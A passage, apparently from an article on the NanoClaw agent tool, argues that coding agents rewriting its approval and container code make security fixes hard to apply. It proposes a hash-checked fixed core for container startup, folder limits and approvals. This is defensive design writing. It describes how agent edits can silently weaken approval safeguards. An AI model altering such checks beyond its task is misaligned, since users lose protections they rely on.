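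Security fixes also become harder to install. In July, NanoClaw fixed a flaw in which approved commands ran with the host's full authority. The fix may not apply cleanly to a copy in which an agent has rewritten the approval code. The user's coding agent then has to merge the two versions, and a mistake could restore the flaw. Users with modified copies can't tell from a public advisory whether they are affected, because it describes versions they no longer run.

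Customization would be safer with a fixed core. NanoCo could publish hashes for the files that start containers, that limit folder access and that handle approvals. The installer could then warn users whose copies differ. Coding agents could still change channels and other features, as long as that code ran in a separate process without the core's authority. NanoClaw already keeps credentials in a separate program, so users can customize the rest and still run the same reviewed version of the credential store.
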